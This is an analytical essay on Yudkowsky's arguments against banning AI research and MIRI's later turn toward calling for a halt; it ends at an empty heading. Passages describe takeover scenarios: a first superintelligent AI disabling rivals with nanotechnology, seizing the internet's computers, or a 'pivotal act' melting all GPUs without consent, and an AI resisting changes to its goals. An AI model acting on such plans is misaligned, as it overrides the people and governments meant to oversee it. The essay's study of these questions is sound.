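# Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a ban on AI research cannot replace solving AI safety

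## The proposal to give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky's reply in 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), has long warned that a machine much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. This warning raises the question of why governments do not simply forbid such machines. Yudkowsky gave one answer in 2001 and another in a chapter published in 2008, which argued that a ban cannot replace the work of making AI safe. Since 2023 he has called for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. Whether this contradicts his earlier position depends on whether he was claiming that a ban on AI cannot work at all, or that a ban, even if it holds for a while, leaves the problem of safe AI unsolved. In 2001 he made both claims but mainly argued the first.

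In 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's own account, its founders set out to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though MIRI now wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the safety problem. The institute's first official purpose, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

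"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Most researchers now speak of "alignment", the problem of making an AI's goals what its makers intend. A self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky also called a "seed AI", can understand and rewrite its own design. Since each improvement may make it better at finding the next, he thought such a system might pass the human level very quickly and become a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The argument also relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a trend that for decades made computing power steadily cheaper.

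### Joy's case for relinquishment

Yudkowsky was answering a proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that some technologies are too dangerous to develop, though he took care to show that he was not hostile to machines. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because they would require little beyond knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials, protected information and, at least for a time, the resources of a state. The products of the new technologies could also copy themselves, so one that got out of control would multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy expected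 the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot.

Joy rejected other ways of avoiding the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields could be dangerous themselves, since a nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere might attack the biosphere. He instead proposed relinquishment, a deliberate decision by society not to develop a technology at all, which included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not want to give up all technology, and thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care.

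Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy hoped that the abolition of nuclear weapons would come next and help form a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. He acknowledged that verification would be difficult, because inspectors struggle when forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and the new technologies, unlike the atomic bomb, do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. Enforcement would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle on their colleagues.

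The precedent has some value because it shows a great power giving up a weapon on the grounds that the knowledge would spread. It applies less well to AI, which differs most from germ weapons in that companies expect to earn a great deal of money from it. Joy said the same about all three of his technologies.

Critics attacked Joy's essay within months. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More challenged Joy's hope that humanity might agree "as a species". More objected that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised huge benefits and military advantage, and that they had already failed to stop the spread of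 nuclear weapons. The political half of Yudkowsky's reply had therefore been published before he wrote it, and he added the connection to the falling price of computing.

### Why Yudkowsky distrusted regulation

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length design study that the Singularity Institute published in June of that year, closes with a chapter on policy. The chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Before discussing these options, Yudkowsky warned against a mistake in comparing risks. He thought frightened people may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, with a 5% chance of no risk, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first choice leads to extinction about 86% of the time, and the second 20%. He made up the figures for illustration, but they show that he saw a ban as offering a small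 chance of complete safety while making the likely outcome much worse.

Yudkowsky's first objection to regulation was that lawmakers would probably choose the wrong rules. A committee would enforce whatever rules its members found most plausible, and every proposal he had heard demanded some "unbreakable" or "absolute" feature, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought such proposals treated an AI like a resentful human who must be restrained. He instead wanted an AI that can rewrite itself to regard its own goals as possibly mistaken, which would give it a reason to accept correction. An AI that is certain of its goals has a motive to resist anyone who tries to change them. He expected lawmakers to see the features he considered essential as loopholes.

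Yudkowsky also concluded that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed and that a court could verify had been followed. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can check for that encryption fairly easily, but cannot check whether an AI's programmers deceived themselves while explaining their moral intentions to it. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. People who do not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

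This is still a strong argument against certifying AI designs as safe, but it is a much weaker argument against prohibition. Enforcing a ban only requires detecting that somebody is building an AI, which is easier to prove in court than whether the AI is safe.

Yudkowsky's alternative to the regulator is harder to defend. He trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem of Friendliness. Bill Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that researchers would not be the ones to decide. He expected corporations to build AIs that pursue profit and governments to build AIs that pursue power, unless a public movement forced regulation on them, as such movements had done for cars and household chemicals. Yudkowsky (2003) replied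 in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the danger was accident rather than greed. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe if its researchers did not understand enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. That may well be true, but it does not show that the leading researchers will understand enough, and Yudkowsky's own account of computing power gives a reason to doubt that they will.

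### From a noncompliant state to a lone hacker

In that account, the more computing power researchers have, the less insight they need to build an AI. Yudkowsky pictures the intelligence required as a line that lies far above the human level and sinks slowly as computers improve. The best current AI projects are a row of peaks below the line, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak.

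Faster computers reduce the talent needed to build an AI, but they do not obviously make it easier to make one Friendly, which Yudkowsky took to be a problem of architecture and understanding. While computers are weak, only a genius can build an AI, and a genius may also see how to make it safe. Later, building an AI takes much less talent than making it Friendly. With vast computing power "any good hacker" might build one, and with a machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, people might create one by accident. This is a problem for the trust in bright researchers, because as computing gets cheaper, the leading project needs less brilliance to succeed.

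Yudkowsky combined this trade-off with a political argument against relinquishment. He allowed that a ban on cloning or genetically modified food can succeed if it keeps the technology rare. A ban on AI or nanotechnology, which he called "catalytic", must prevent anyone from ever developing the technology. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish, and Yudkowsky replied that there is no such "we". A humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries would adopt a policy against AI. Moore's law would continue, and the falling cost of computing would bring AI within reach of the states outside the ban, then of noncompliant factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually, intelligence might emerge in some network without anyone intending it.

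The argument that explicitly works down to a single person in a basement comes from the 2001 text. The 2008 chapter instead sorts plans by how many people have to cooperate in them.

The political premises are that states will not all agree to a ban, and that those who defy it will care less about safety. The hardware premises are that chips will keep getting cheaper during the ban, that computing power can substitute for insight, and that enough of it will end up in private hands. The political premises alone show only that a foreign government could have an AI programme. That problem is serious but familiar, since governments have some practice in watching and bargaining with one another. The hardware premises are needed to conclude that someone could build AI in a basement, where governments would have nobody to bargain with.

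Yudkowsky challenged anyone who thought governments could also stop Moore's law to first bring about, "just as a test case", the worldwide relinquishment of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Alternatively, they could turn the United Nations into a planetwide liberal democracy. The reasoning is that computers are useful to nearly everyone, so progress in computing must be harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Joy had also chosen nuclear weapons as an example, as a next step towards a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies. He had pointed out that cutting the world's arsenals to a hundred warheads would be far easier than abolishing them and would still remove the threat of extinction.

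The test is a fair measure of political unity, and the world has not passed it. It is a less exact measure of whether governments could hold back computing, because abolition would require states to give up weapons they already rely on, while a limit on future chips would take away something nobody has yet. A limit would also mainly affect the few companies that make chips.

Hibbard made that last point in 2003, after Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name a specific, enforceable rule that would improve the odds. In a message of 29 May in the same thread, Hibbard proposed regulating every learning machine capable of more than about 10^15 operations per second. The strict version of his plan reserved such machines for a government project. He noted that chip factories are much less widespread than chips, so manufacturers could build in a mechanism that shuts a chip down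 when someone links it into a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy would extend the system abroad. Three days earlier, Hibbard had agreed that banning AI outright was technically impossible, but he thought outlaw projects would fall behind because they would have to hide their computers and staff.

Hibbard also listed what could defeat his plan, including a design that reached human-level intelligence on a ten-thousandth of the permitted computing power, and a dictator who bought a million games consoles. The first is more serious, because an inspector of large machines would not notice it. Still, Hibbard had answered the challenge concretely, and he disputed the hardware premises, which More and Kurzweil had not needed to discuss. Yudkowsky had already granted part of the case on 10 May, when he wrote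 that the largest computers were the most dangerous because people who did not know what they were doing might use them to create an AI by brute force. This is a reason to monitor large computers, though he did not draw that conclusion then.

### The harm of a failed ban, and the alternative

Yudkowsky argued that trying to ban AI would be harmful as well as futile. If opponents of AI won enough power to start banning it, academics could no longer spread and improve the theory of Friendly AI, and all projects would disappear from public view. The lead would pass to states or factions that were less likely to care about Friendliness, though he admitted that some might. AI would also arrive later relative to computing power, which he thought was bad because whoever built it would have more powerful machines and need less understanding. And it would arrive later relative to nanotechnology, a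 danger he hoped a Friendly AI would help to manage. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do damage by teaching the public that AI is evil and discrediting safety research too. He did not expect the campaigners to notice these harms, because people who want to stop a technology entirely seldom plan for it arriving anyway.

Yudkowsky conceded that a ban might delay the technology. Relinquishment makes sense, he wrote, if a delay of a few years is worth having a noncompliant state or faction develop the technology first. In 2001 he thought it was not worth it, but that judgment depends heavily on what happens to safety research in the meantime. As he said, postponing work on Friendly AI does not make the problem easier. But if AI were postponed while that work continued, the theorists would have more years to work on a problem that would be no harder at the end of them. Yudkowsky did not treat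 this as an available option. The ban he had in mind would also stop the safety work, and the institute planned in any case to build the AI and make it Friendly in a single project.

That plan was an instance of selective support, which means choosing a preferred technology and accelerating it. Its attraction is that each additional supporter of Friendly AI does some good from the start, whereas a ban may fail completely even if most of the world obeys it. The Singularity Institute therefore ran its own project, urged others to take Friendliness seriously and tried to spread its theory. A ban would also have put the Institute out of business. This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it is relevant to his judgment that a small group of able researchers has a much better chance of success than a treaty.

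Selective support for careful developers also has a gap, because it does not stop careless ones. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found it hard to imagine SIAI reaching true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense, and asked what would then prevent others from building unsafe AI.

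## The 2008 argument that a halt would need everyone's cooperation

Yudkowsky restated his case in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). His draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the chapter in July 2008 in their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, alongside chapters on nuclear war, terrorism and natural disasters. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that falling computing prices would eventually let a lone hacker build AI. In the chapter he asked more generally how many people must cooperate for any plan to reduce a risk to work.

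He spread the argument over sections 10 to 13 of the draft and did not number its steps. They amount to this:

1. A single AI that passes some threshold of intelligence could wipe out humanity, whatever everyone else has agreed to do.
2. A halt therefore fails if even one capable group refuses to take part, and nobody can get every group to take part.
3. Growing computing power lowers the understanding needed to build an AI, so more groups become capable over time.
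4. Growing computing power does not make it easier to build a Friendly AI.
5. Friendly AI needs years of preparation, and nobody can count on artificially enhanced humans arriving first to do the work.
6. If the first AI past the threshold is Friendly, it could protect humanity from later ones, and one group could build it.

Conclusion: people should start work on Friendly AI now, and a halt cannot take its place.

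Yudkowsky rejected the simplest argument for a ban, that a powerful AI could destroy humanity and so nobody should build one. In the printed text, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, he lists it as an example of the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would do so only if it wanted to. Likewise, an AI that could kill everyone might not want to, and Yudkowsky thought the real task was to choose what it would want.

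### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans into three kinds. A unanimous strategy can fail catastrophically because of a single defector or a small group of them. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to do a particular task. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and remarked that people propose them anyway.

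He was less dismissive of majoritarian strategies. He wrote that they sometimes work if their supporters have decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents. But he cautioned that history books mostly record the movements that had some effect, and that success also depends on luck and on the public's willingness to listen. He advised people not to attempt such a plan unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it. He thought local strategies were usually more practical, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics.

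Yudkowsky then applied this scheme to speeding up, slowing down and halting technologies. He ranked them only briefly, but the reasons follow from his definitions. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, since a group can bring it closer with its own money and researchers, whatever others do. Slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, because if most researchers and funders stop, the few who continue will take longer. Halting it "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy", because those few will eventually finish. He suggested that people ask how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and which they would like to see arrive first.

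A majoritarian plan can tolerate defectors only if the harm each can do is limited. If most factories cut their emissions, the air gets cleaner even though some factories cheat. But if any one builder can cause human extinction, the restraint of the others does not make up for it. If a hundred groups could each build a lethal AI, and each independently had a 99% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In his foreword to the book, the astronomer Martin Rees expressed the same worry about engineered germs and computer attacks, asking how the "global village" could cope with its village idiots when "even one could be too many".

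The defector could mean well. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* explains that when many well-meaning people can each do something that is in fact harmful, the chance that at least one of them does it grows with the number who act on their own judgment.

Even if one defector is enough to break a halt, it does not follow that a halt is impossible, because a halt needs everyone to comply but not to agree. Governments enforce most laws against people who would rather not obey them. If most of the powerful states wanted to stop AI and could find and close down the remaining projects, a halt would need only majority support, though enforcement would still have to be almost perfect.

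Yudkowsky wrote that whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural feature of the space of possible AIs, which people can no more decide than they can the speed of light. He is right that people can't decide whether a lethal design exists. But how many people own a machine that can run it depends partly on what governments allow, as Hibbard pointed out in 2003 when he proposed controls on large computers.

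### Whether one AI could decide the outcome

Whether AI allows a majoritarian strategy depends on what the first powerful AIs can do. Yudkowsky therefore worked through several scenarios and listed the assumptions behind each.

A majoritarian strategy suits a scenario with many AIs, most of them Friendly. It assumes that the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and that a Friendly majority can protect people from an unFriendly minority. Yudkowsky compared this with civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do damage but could not bring down everyone else. Most researchers would not want to build a hostile AI, so once somebody knew how to build a Friendly one, others would copy the method. Legislation could help by requiring researchers to publish their plans for making their AIs Friendly, or by penalising those whose AIs did damage. Such laws would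 not need to prevent every mistake. He had been much more hostile to regulation in 2001, when he expected lawmakers to enforce the wrong rules.

He also described an easier case, in which even one Friendly AI could work with human institutions to fend off any number of hostile ones. This might hold if the institutions could reliably tell the two apart and gave the Friendly AIs only revocable power.

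Yudkowsky thought a first-mover effect more likely, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some key threshold of intelligence. This requires that the first AI past the threshold could exterminate humanity if it were unFriendly. If it were Friendly, it would have to be able to prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to secure the future. His example from nature was our own species, which reached the threshold slightly before its close relatives, the chimpanzees, and ended up with all the technology.

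The threshold might be the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain ends after about 1,700, whereas at 1.0006 it can go on indefinitely. The lead might also come from infrastructure. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, invents nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and uses it to disable the rival's research. The first AI to take over the internet's computers might also keep all later ones out.

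He said he could not calculate the probability of such a sudden jump, but he thought it was the most likely course. He argued for preparing for one even without being sure, because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump would probably stay Friendly through slow growth too. In the same way, a bridge designed for trucks will also carry cars, though one designed for cars may collapse under a truck. If no jump came, researchers could switch to making most AIs Friendly.

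Readers can accept the first-mover effect without accepting Yudkowsky's timetable, in which a superintelligence might acquire nanotechnology within about a week. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, in a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called some of the claimed speeds implausible, but added that the argument only requires a first mover to have an important advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves.

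The first-mover effect makes a local strategy possible, though very difficult. Somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place, but they must do it on the first try and before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.

In the last scenario, no local strategy works. A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI is powerful enough to stop researchers from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs, the AI that kills everyone, eventually turns up. Only a unanimous decision to stop building AIs would help, and he thought people would never reach one, so in this scenario "we are doomed". He was glad that the scenario seemed unlikely. The same objection applies to building AIs that choose never to grow beyond a fixed level. If these capped AIs cannot defeat uncapped ones or stop people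 from building them, they make no difference.

Friendly AI fails in this scenario just as a ban does. Yudkowsky's preference for Friendly AI over a ban therefore depends on premise 6, that the first superintelligence could stop the dealing. It could, for example, enforce a ban itself, using abilities that no government has. If premise 6 is false, his argument against relinquishment still holds, but he has no working alternative.

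### Computing power and "Moore's Law of Mad Science"

Yudkowsky's claim about hardware implies that the number of potential defectors, which the argument so far treats as fixed, grows as computing power increases. He held, as he had in 2001, that more computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly, and he considered it a net harm. This was one reason he wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, which he thought could produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined.

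Yudkowsky summed up the effect of cheaper computing as "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every eighteen months, or about 13 points in 20 years. This is a quip, and nobody has measured the threshold or how fast it falls, but taking it literally shows why a modest drop would matter. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the threshold fell from 160 to 147, the share of people above it would rise from about one in 32,000 to about one in 1,200. After 20 years, a ban would have to restrain more than 25 times as many people.

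The claim that computing power does nothing for safety may be a little too strong. Yudkowsky described how engineers use software to check mathematical proofs that a computer chip works correctly, and suggested that an AI might verify changes to its own code in a similar way. Faster machines help with such checking. But he also noted that the search for a proof grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so it still needs human insight to guide it, and that checking cannot show that the programmers chose the right goal.

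In a later paper from his institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave hardware less weight. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and that Moore's law would not solve. The two positions are compatible, since faster computers can reduce the insight required without removing the need for it. But if insight is the main obstacle, cheap chips alone would undermine a ban more slowly than the quip suggests, and the spread of new ideas would matter more.

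### Why he would not wait

If the number of people able to build an AI keeps rising, safety research has to finish before one of them succeeds. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the research had to start long before anyone needed the result.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that nobody could invent Friendly AI at the last moment and add it to an existing design as a module. He thought that the most powerful methods of his day were unsuitable for it. Neural networks, which learn from examples, did not let their users see how they reached a decision. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by trial and selection, did not precisely preserve the goal it was given. He feared that researchers would end up with a catalogue of mature techniques that could produce an unFriendly AI, but would have to redo three decades of work to produce a Friendly one.

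The other reason was the time it takes to train people. Yudkowsky cited a "ten-year rule" from research on expertise, that nobody performs outstandingly in a field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at four but needed another 13 years to write outstanding ones. No existing course of study prepared researchers for Friendly AI, which drew on fields from decision theory to evolutionary biology. Money could not make up for a late start either. Yudkowsky expected that if a foundation offered a hundred million dollars for the subject, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals without becoming interested in the problem. He preferred to give multi-year grants to talented young people who had already taken it up.

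Some people hoped to make humans smarter first and let them build the AI. Yudkowsky said he had considered working on this approach, called human intelligence augmentation, at the start of his career. He discussed an extreme version, in which scientists scan a person's brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then upgrade it. He argued that by the time they could do this, they would have far more computing power than an AI requires and probably a much better science of the mind, so somebody would build an AI first. He compared the plan to gradually enlarging a living bird, without killing it, until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane from scratch.

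Yudkowsky also objected to milder methods of enhancing human intelligence. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would add little, he argued, because people that intelligent already exist. Raising a Nobel laureate's intelligence beyond the human range might drive the person mad, or produce someone clever and malicious enough to build a dangerous AI. He also feared that regulators would not approve the experiments and that biological methods would take too long.

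But he was openly unsure of all this. He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation, said that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans built a Friendly AI first, and added that he might change jobs if a better method appeared. Still, he refused to stop work on Friendly AI and wait for augmented humans, because waiting would be fatal if augmentation took longer than AI. This is a good reason for one group not to stop while everyone else carries on. It does not apply in the same way to a halt that stops the others too, because such a halt would change which technology arrives first. Yudkowsky doubted that people had enough influence over technology to do that.

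### A ban as a substitute and a ban as a delay

Yudkowsky did not think humanity could continue for thousands or millions of years without some mind exceeding the present limit of intelligence. People would have to face the problem sooner or later, and a ban would not solve it. He wrote in his conclusion that, with the mixture of wisdom and foolishness familiar from history, humanity might last "another decade, even another century, but not another million years".

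This is a strong argument, based on modest assumptions, against a ban as a substitute for safety research. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is less than one in 20,000, but it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, which is two of the ten-year training periods that Yudkowsky thought researchers needed. So a ban that is nearly certain to fail eventually can still be very useful until then.

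The hardware premise makes this less reassuring, because it implies that the ban weakens over time. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and doubles every five years, the ban has an 86% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 46% chance of lasting 20 and about a 19% chance of lasting 25. These rates are invented, but they show how premise 3 limits the time a ban can provide, though the early years are still worth having.

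By Yudkowsky's own classification, a ban that most countries obey and that delays AI by some years is a majoritarian strategy, because it slows the technology down. He considers such strategies difficult but sometimes possible. A ban has to be unanimous only if it must last forever.

Several of his remarks also suggest that he should have valued extra time. He thought it more likely that Friendly AI was solvable but that "no one will get around to solving it in time" than that it was impossible. He agreed that augmented humans would make the problem easier, but objected to relying on them mainly because they would come too late. He also wrote that the only defence against a hostile AI is not to build it, which he called "excellent advice". He was writing there about hostile AI, not endorsing a ban on all AI research, but he did recognise that not building something can be a safety measure.

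As in 2001, Yudkowsky did not discuss a temporary worldwide ban during which safety research continues, but the chapter contains reasons to be sceptical of one. In 2006 hardly anyone worked on Friendly AI, so there was not yet a field that could use the extra years. Campaigning for a ban might also have taken decades of effort that a small group could have put into research. And if computers improved during the ban while safety theory did not, AI would be easier to build when the ban ended but no easier to make safe. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly safety research advances compared with the means of building AI, which the 2008 argument does not settle.

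By 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors were putting the political claim more mildly. They wrote that AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it offered would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", and they kept Friendly AI as their institute's main approach. In the same paper they recommended research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

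## From building Friendly AI to calling for a worldwide halt, 2009–2024

If a halt was impossible and one capable group could build a Friendly AI, some group had to build it. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was first to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then to "go and actually build one". He gave the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

MIRI (2024) recalled in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities of people interested in extinction risks and clear reasoning, and that it turned to research on the foundations of alignment in 2013. Its 2013 bylaws committed it to building a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary", and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, hoped this would never be necessary.

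Yudkowsky still leaned towards building a Friendly AI. In October 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic). In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem. He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did need a project far more worried about safety than any that existed. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an unrelated project that was about to finish its AI.

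That view follows from Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that nobody can add Friendliness to an existing design. Steinhardt disputed the claim, arguing that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later they could add Friendliness. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained an opaque learned vision system. If they were right, a small institute could have helped whoever built advanced AI first.

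### The dispute over MIRI's plan

MIRI later lowered its aim, around 2016 according to one person who followed its work but wasn't confident of the year. It had hoped to design an AI that would look after humanity's interests indefinitely. After the change, it wanted a limited AI, good enough at science and engineering to stabilise the world so that people could solve the full problem later. MIRI called the stabilising step a "pivotal act", meaning one that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered discussions of melting all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most modern AI). She recalled suggesting that AI be used to earn billions of dollars instead, and colleagues replying that the act had to be much bigger.

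Melting every GPU would amount to a worldwide halt, so MIRI's technical plan had become partly a way to have a machine impose one without asking for anyone's consent.

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had criticised MIRI's plans since 2004, argued that building a world-altering Friendly AI had been a bad plan even on what people knew in 2013. A small team working quickly and in secret could not get its work properly checked. Dai pointed out that even cryptographic methods with published security proofs had been found to be insecure years later. MIRI would also have had to settle disputed questions of moral philosophy against a deadline. Dai thought the plan had drawn attention and money away from people who wanted to pause AI, though one reply asked for evidence. Dai had earlier proposed delaying AI while society used cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who could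 then work on safety.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that the case for the plan had always been that every alternative was worse, so a list of its faults could not refute it. He expected superintelligence to require ideas more than computing power, so a delay would only postpone it. He also thought extra geniuses would speed up dangerous research along with safety research.

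Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, objected when Dai wrote that MIRI planned to build an AI "to take over the world". He saw an enormous difference between trying to do that and advising whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway. Dai changed the wording. The 2011 video shows that building a Friendly AI was the stated aim at that time. How long MIRI expected to build it itself is less clear, because it kept most of its research confidential for four or five years, a period Habryka said he understood much less well.

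The research did not succeed. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

### "Earth was never going to go down that route"

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of anonymous invitees about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, appeared that November. When someone asked whether the reasons for his pessimism were technical or political, he said they were technical, because nobody knew how to align an AI powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one within "3 months or 2 years".

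The questioner thought this still sounded like a political problem, since humanity as a whole could not agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, "but Earth was never going to go down that route". He said that "we have a technical problem" given any plausible amount of cooperation.

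Yudkowsky repeated his 2008 premise that nobody can get every group to join a halt, and now added a rough timeline. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first and someone else to follow a year later. Two years after that, it would start to reach Facebook's researchers, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another. In 2001 he had expected falling computer prices to bring AI to home hobbyists, but theft could bring it to them much sooner.

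In a 2008 discussion, a participant asked whether trying to make the public afraid of AI research was hopeless. Yudkowsky said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first. Another participant said public hostility had surely delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public had rejected every form of it, including the good ones, and had driven the science to other countries.

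In his first answer, Yudkowsky also said that even a handful of major governments could not prevent disaster if they "aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things", but he left open what they could do if they were willing.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe. In the fourth item he argued that people cannot simply choose to leave AGI unbuilt, since GPUs are already all over the world and researchers keep finding and publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline for solving AI safety, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

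The exception is very demanding, but it specifies what a lasting halt would have to include. Yudkowsky also wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. A halt can give researchers more time but not unlimited retries, and he thought getting alignment right on the first critical try would be a terrible challenge even with unlimited time.

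### Grace's case for slowing down

Other people worried about extinction were less ready to dismiss delay. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that her colleagues thought they might design a godlike machine that would save the world, yet considered it delusional to think they could persuade enough people not to build a dangerous one. She argued that the first guess about whether to slow AI should be "probably", without insisting that slowing it was right. She also suspected a habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless. The same confusion between a ban as a substitute for solving AI safety and a ban as a delay weakens the 2008 chapter.

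Grace's evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without a negotiated agreement between them. When someone in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him, but the babies had already been born. Her examples therefore support a ban meant to delay a technology much better than they support one that must never fail.

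Grace also questioned whether rivals are bound to race. In one example, two players can each build a weapon at a cost of one unit. If only one builds, that player takes the other's ten units, so each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. The best choice changes if there is a 50% risk of destroying everything both own, whether one or both build. If the other player holds back, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player builds, a player loses 10 units by holding back and 6 on average by building. Each player's best policy is then to copy the other. With the same payoffs, building is always better if the risk is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%.

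People who think AGI means almost certain death have no reason to race to build it, though others might. Most people building AI put the risk far lower than Yudkowsky did, so much depends on persuading them. Grace thought persuasion was easier than her colleagues assumed. She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and the median machine-learning researcher surveyed gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity.

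### The TIME article

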